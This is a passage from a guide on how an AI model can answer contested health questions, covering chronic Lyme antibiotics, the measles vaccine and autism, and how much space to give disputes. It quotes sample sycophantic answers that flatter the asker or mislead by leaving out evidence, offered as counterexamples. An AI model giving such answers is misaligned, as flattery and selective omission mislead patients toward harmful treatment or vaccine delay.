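This answer responds to each of the patient's claims separately. It accepts that the symptoms are real, allows that some bacteria may have survived, and advises against the treatment. It mentions the trial that favours antibiotics because a patient who found it later might conclude that the assistant had hidden it. The condition in the first sentence matters because someone newly infected does need antibiotics.

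A dismissive assistant might write "Chronic Lyme disease isn't real, and your symptoms are probably stress." This rejects the true claim along with the doubtful ones, and it may send the patient to a clinic that believes her and sells the drugs. A sycophantic assistant might write "You know your body best, so here is how to find a doctor who will prescribe them." Patients know their symptoms best, but that knowledge doesn't show whether an antibiotic will help. Because the treatment can kill, this is the most dangerous of the sycophantic answers for the person asking.

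### Does the measles vaccine cause autism?

> No, the measles vaccine doesn't cause autism. Researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of children with and without the vaccine, and autism was no more common in those who had it. Parents often notice the first signs soon after the injection because children usually get it at about the age when the signs become clear. The CDC's website now suggests that the question is open, but no new study prompted that change. Measles is the bigger danger. It kills between one and three of every 1,000 children who catch it. The vaccine can cause a fever a week or two later, and occasionally a seizure, which needs emergency help. The doctor needs to know before the injection if your child has a weakened immune system or has had a severe reaction to a vaccine. A child who loses words or stops responding to their name should be assessed, whatever vaccines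 they have had.

The answer opens with "No" even though no study can exclude an effect on one child in 100,000. People use the word this way about other well-tested facts, and a hedge here would suggest a real dispute. The assistant can explain the studies' limit if a parent asks. The answer also leaves out what evidence would change it, because including that could sound as if researchers were waiting for a result. If asked, the assistant could say that several large, well-run studies in different countries would have to find more autism in vaccinated children.

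The answer "That myth was debunked years ago, so just vaccinate your child" is factually correct but dismissive. A parent who watched her child lose words after an injection needs an explanation of what she may have seen, and this answer doesn't give one. A sycophantic answer is harder to spot: "You're right to ask. The CDC says studies haven't ruled out a link, and many parents choose to wait." Each sentence could be accurate, but the answer misleads by leaving out the studies and the risk of measles.

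### Why the answers differ

The disagreement takes up about 45 words in the answer on exercise, 30 in the one on antibiotics and 15 in the one on vaccines. These word counts don't measure how many people dissent or how strongly they feel.

The answer on exercise gives the dispute the most space because both sides have some evidence and a patient could reasonably act on either. Patients can also observe a crash after exertion for themselves. On antibiotics, several randomised trials tested the patients' claim directly, so the answer only needs to state the best evidence for the claim and explain why it falls short. On vaccines, the claim has failed in many large studies, and the answer mentions the CDC mainly because an American parent will probably see its page. In a country where no official body had taken that position, an assistant could leave the sentence out.

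These lengths would have to change with the evidence. If a good trial found that supervised exercise helped people who crash after exertion, the first answer would need a new opening sentence and a shorter account of the dispute.

Developers should also test such answers on the people who ask these questions, since readers may misunderstand them. They could ask a patient who has read an answer what she would do next, how many researchers she thinks agree with each claim, and which symptoms she would see a doctor about. If she thought after reading the Lyme answer that experts were evenly split, the answer would need rewriting even if every sentence in it were correct.
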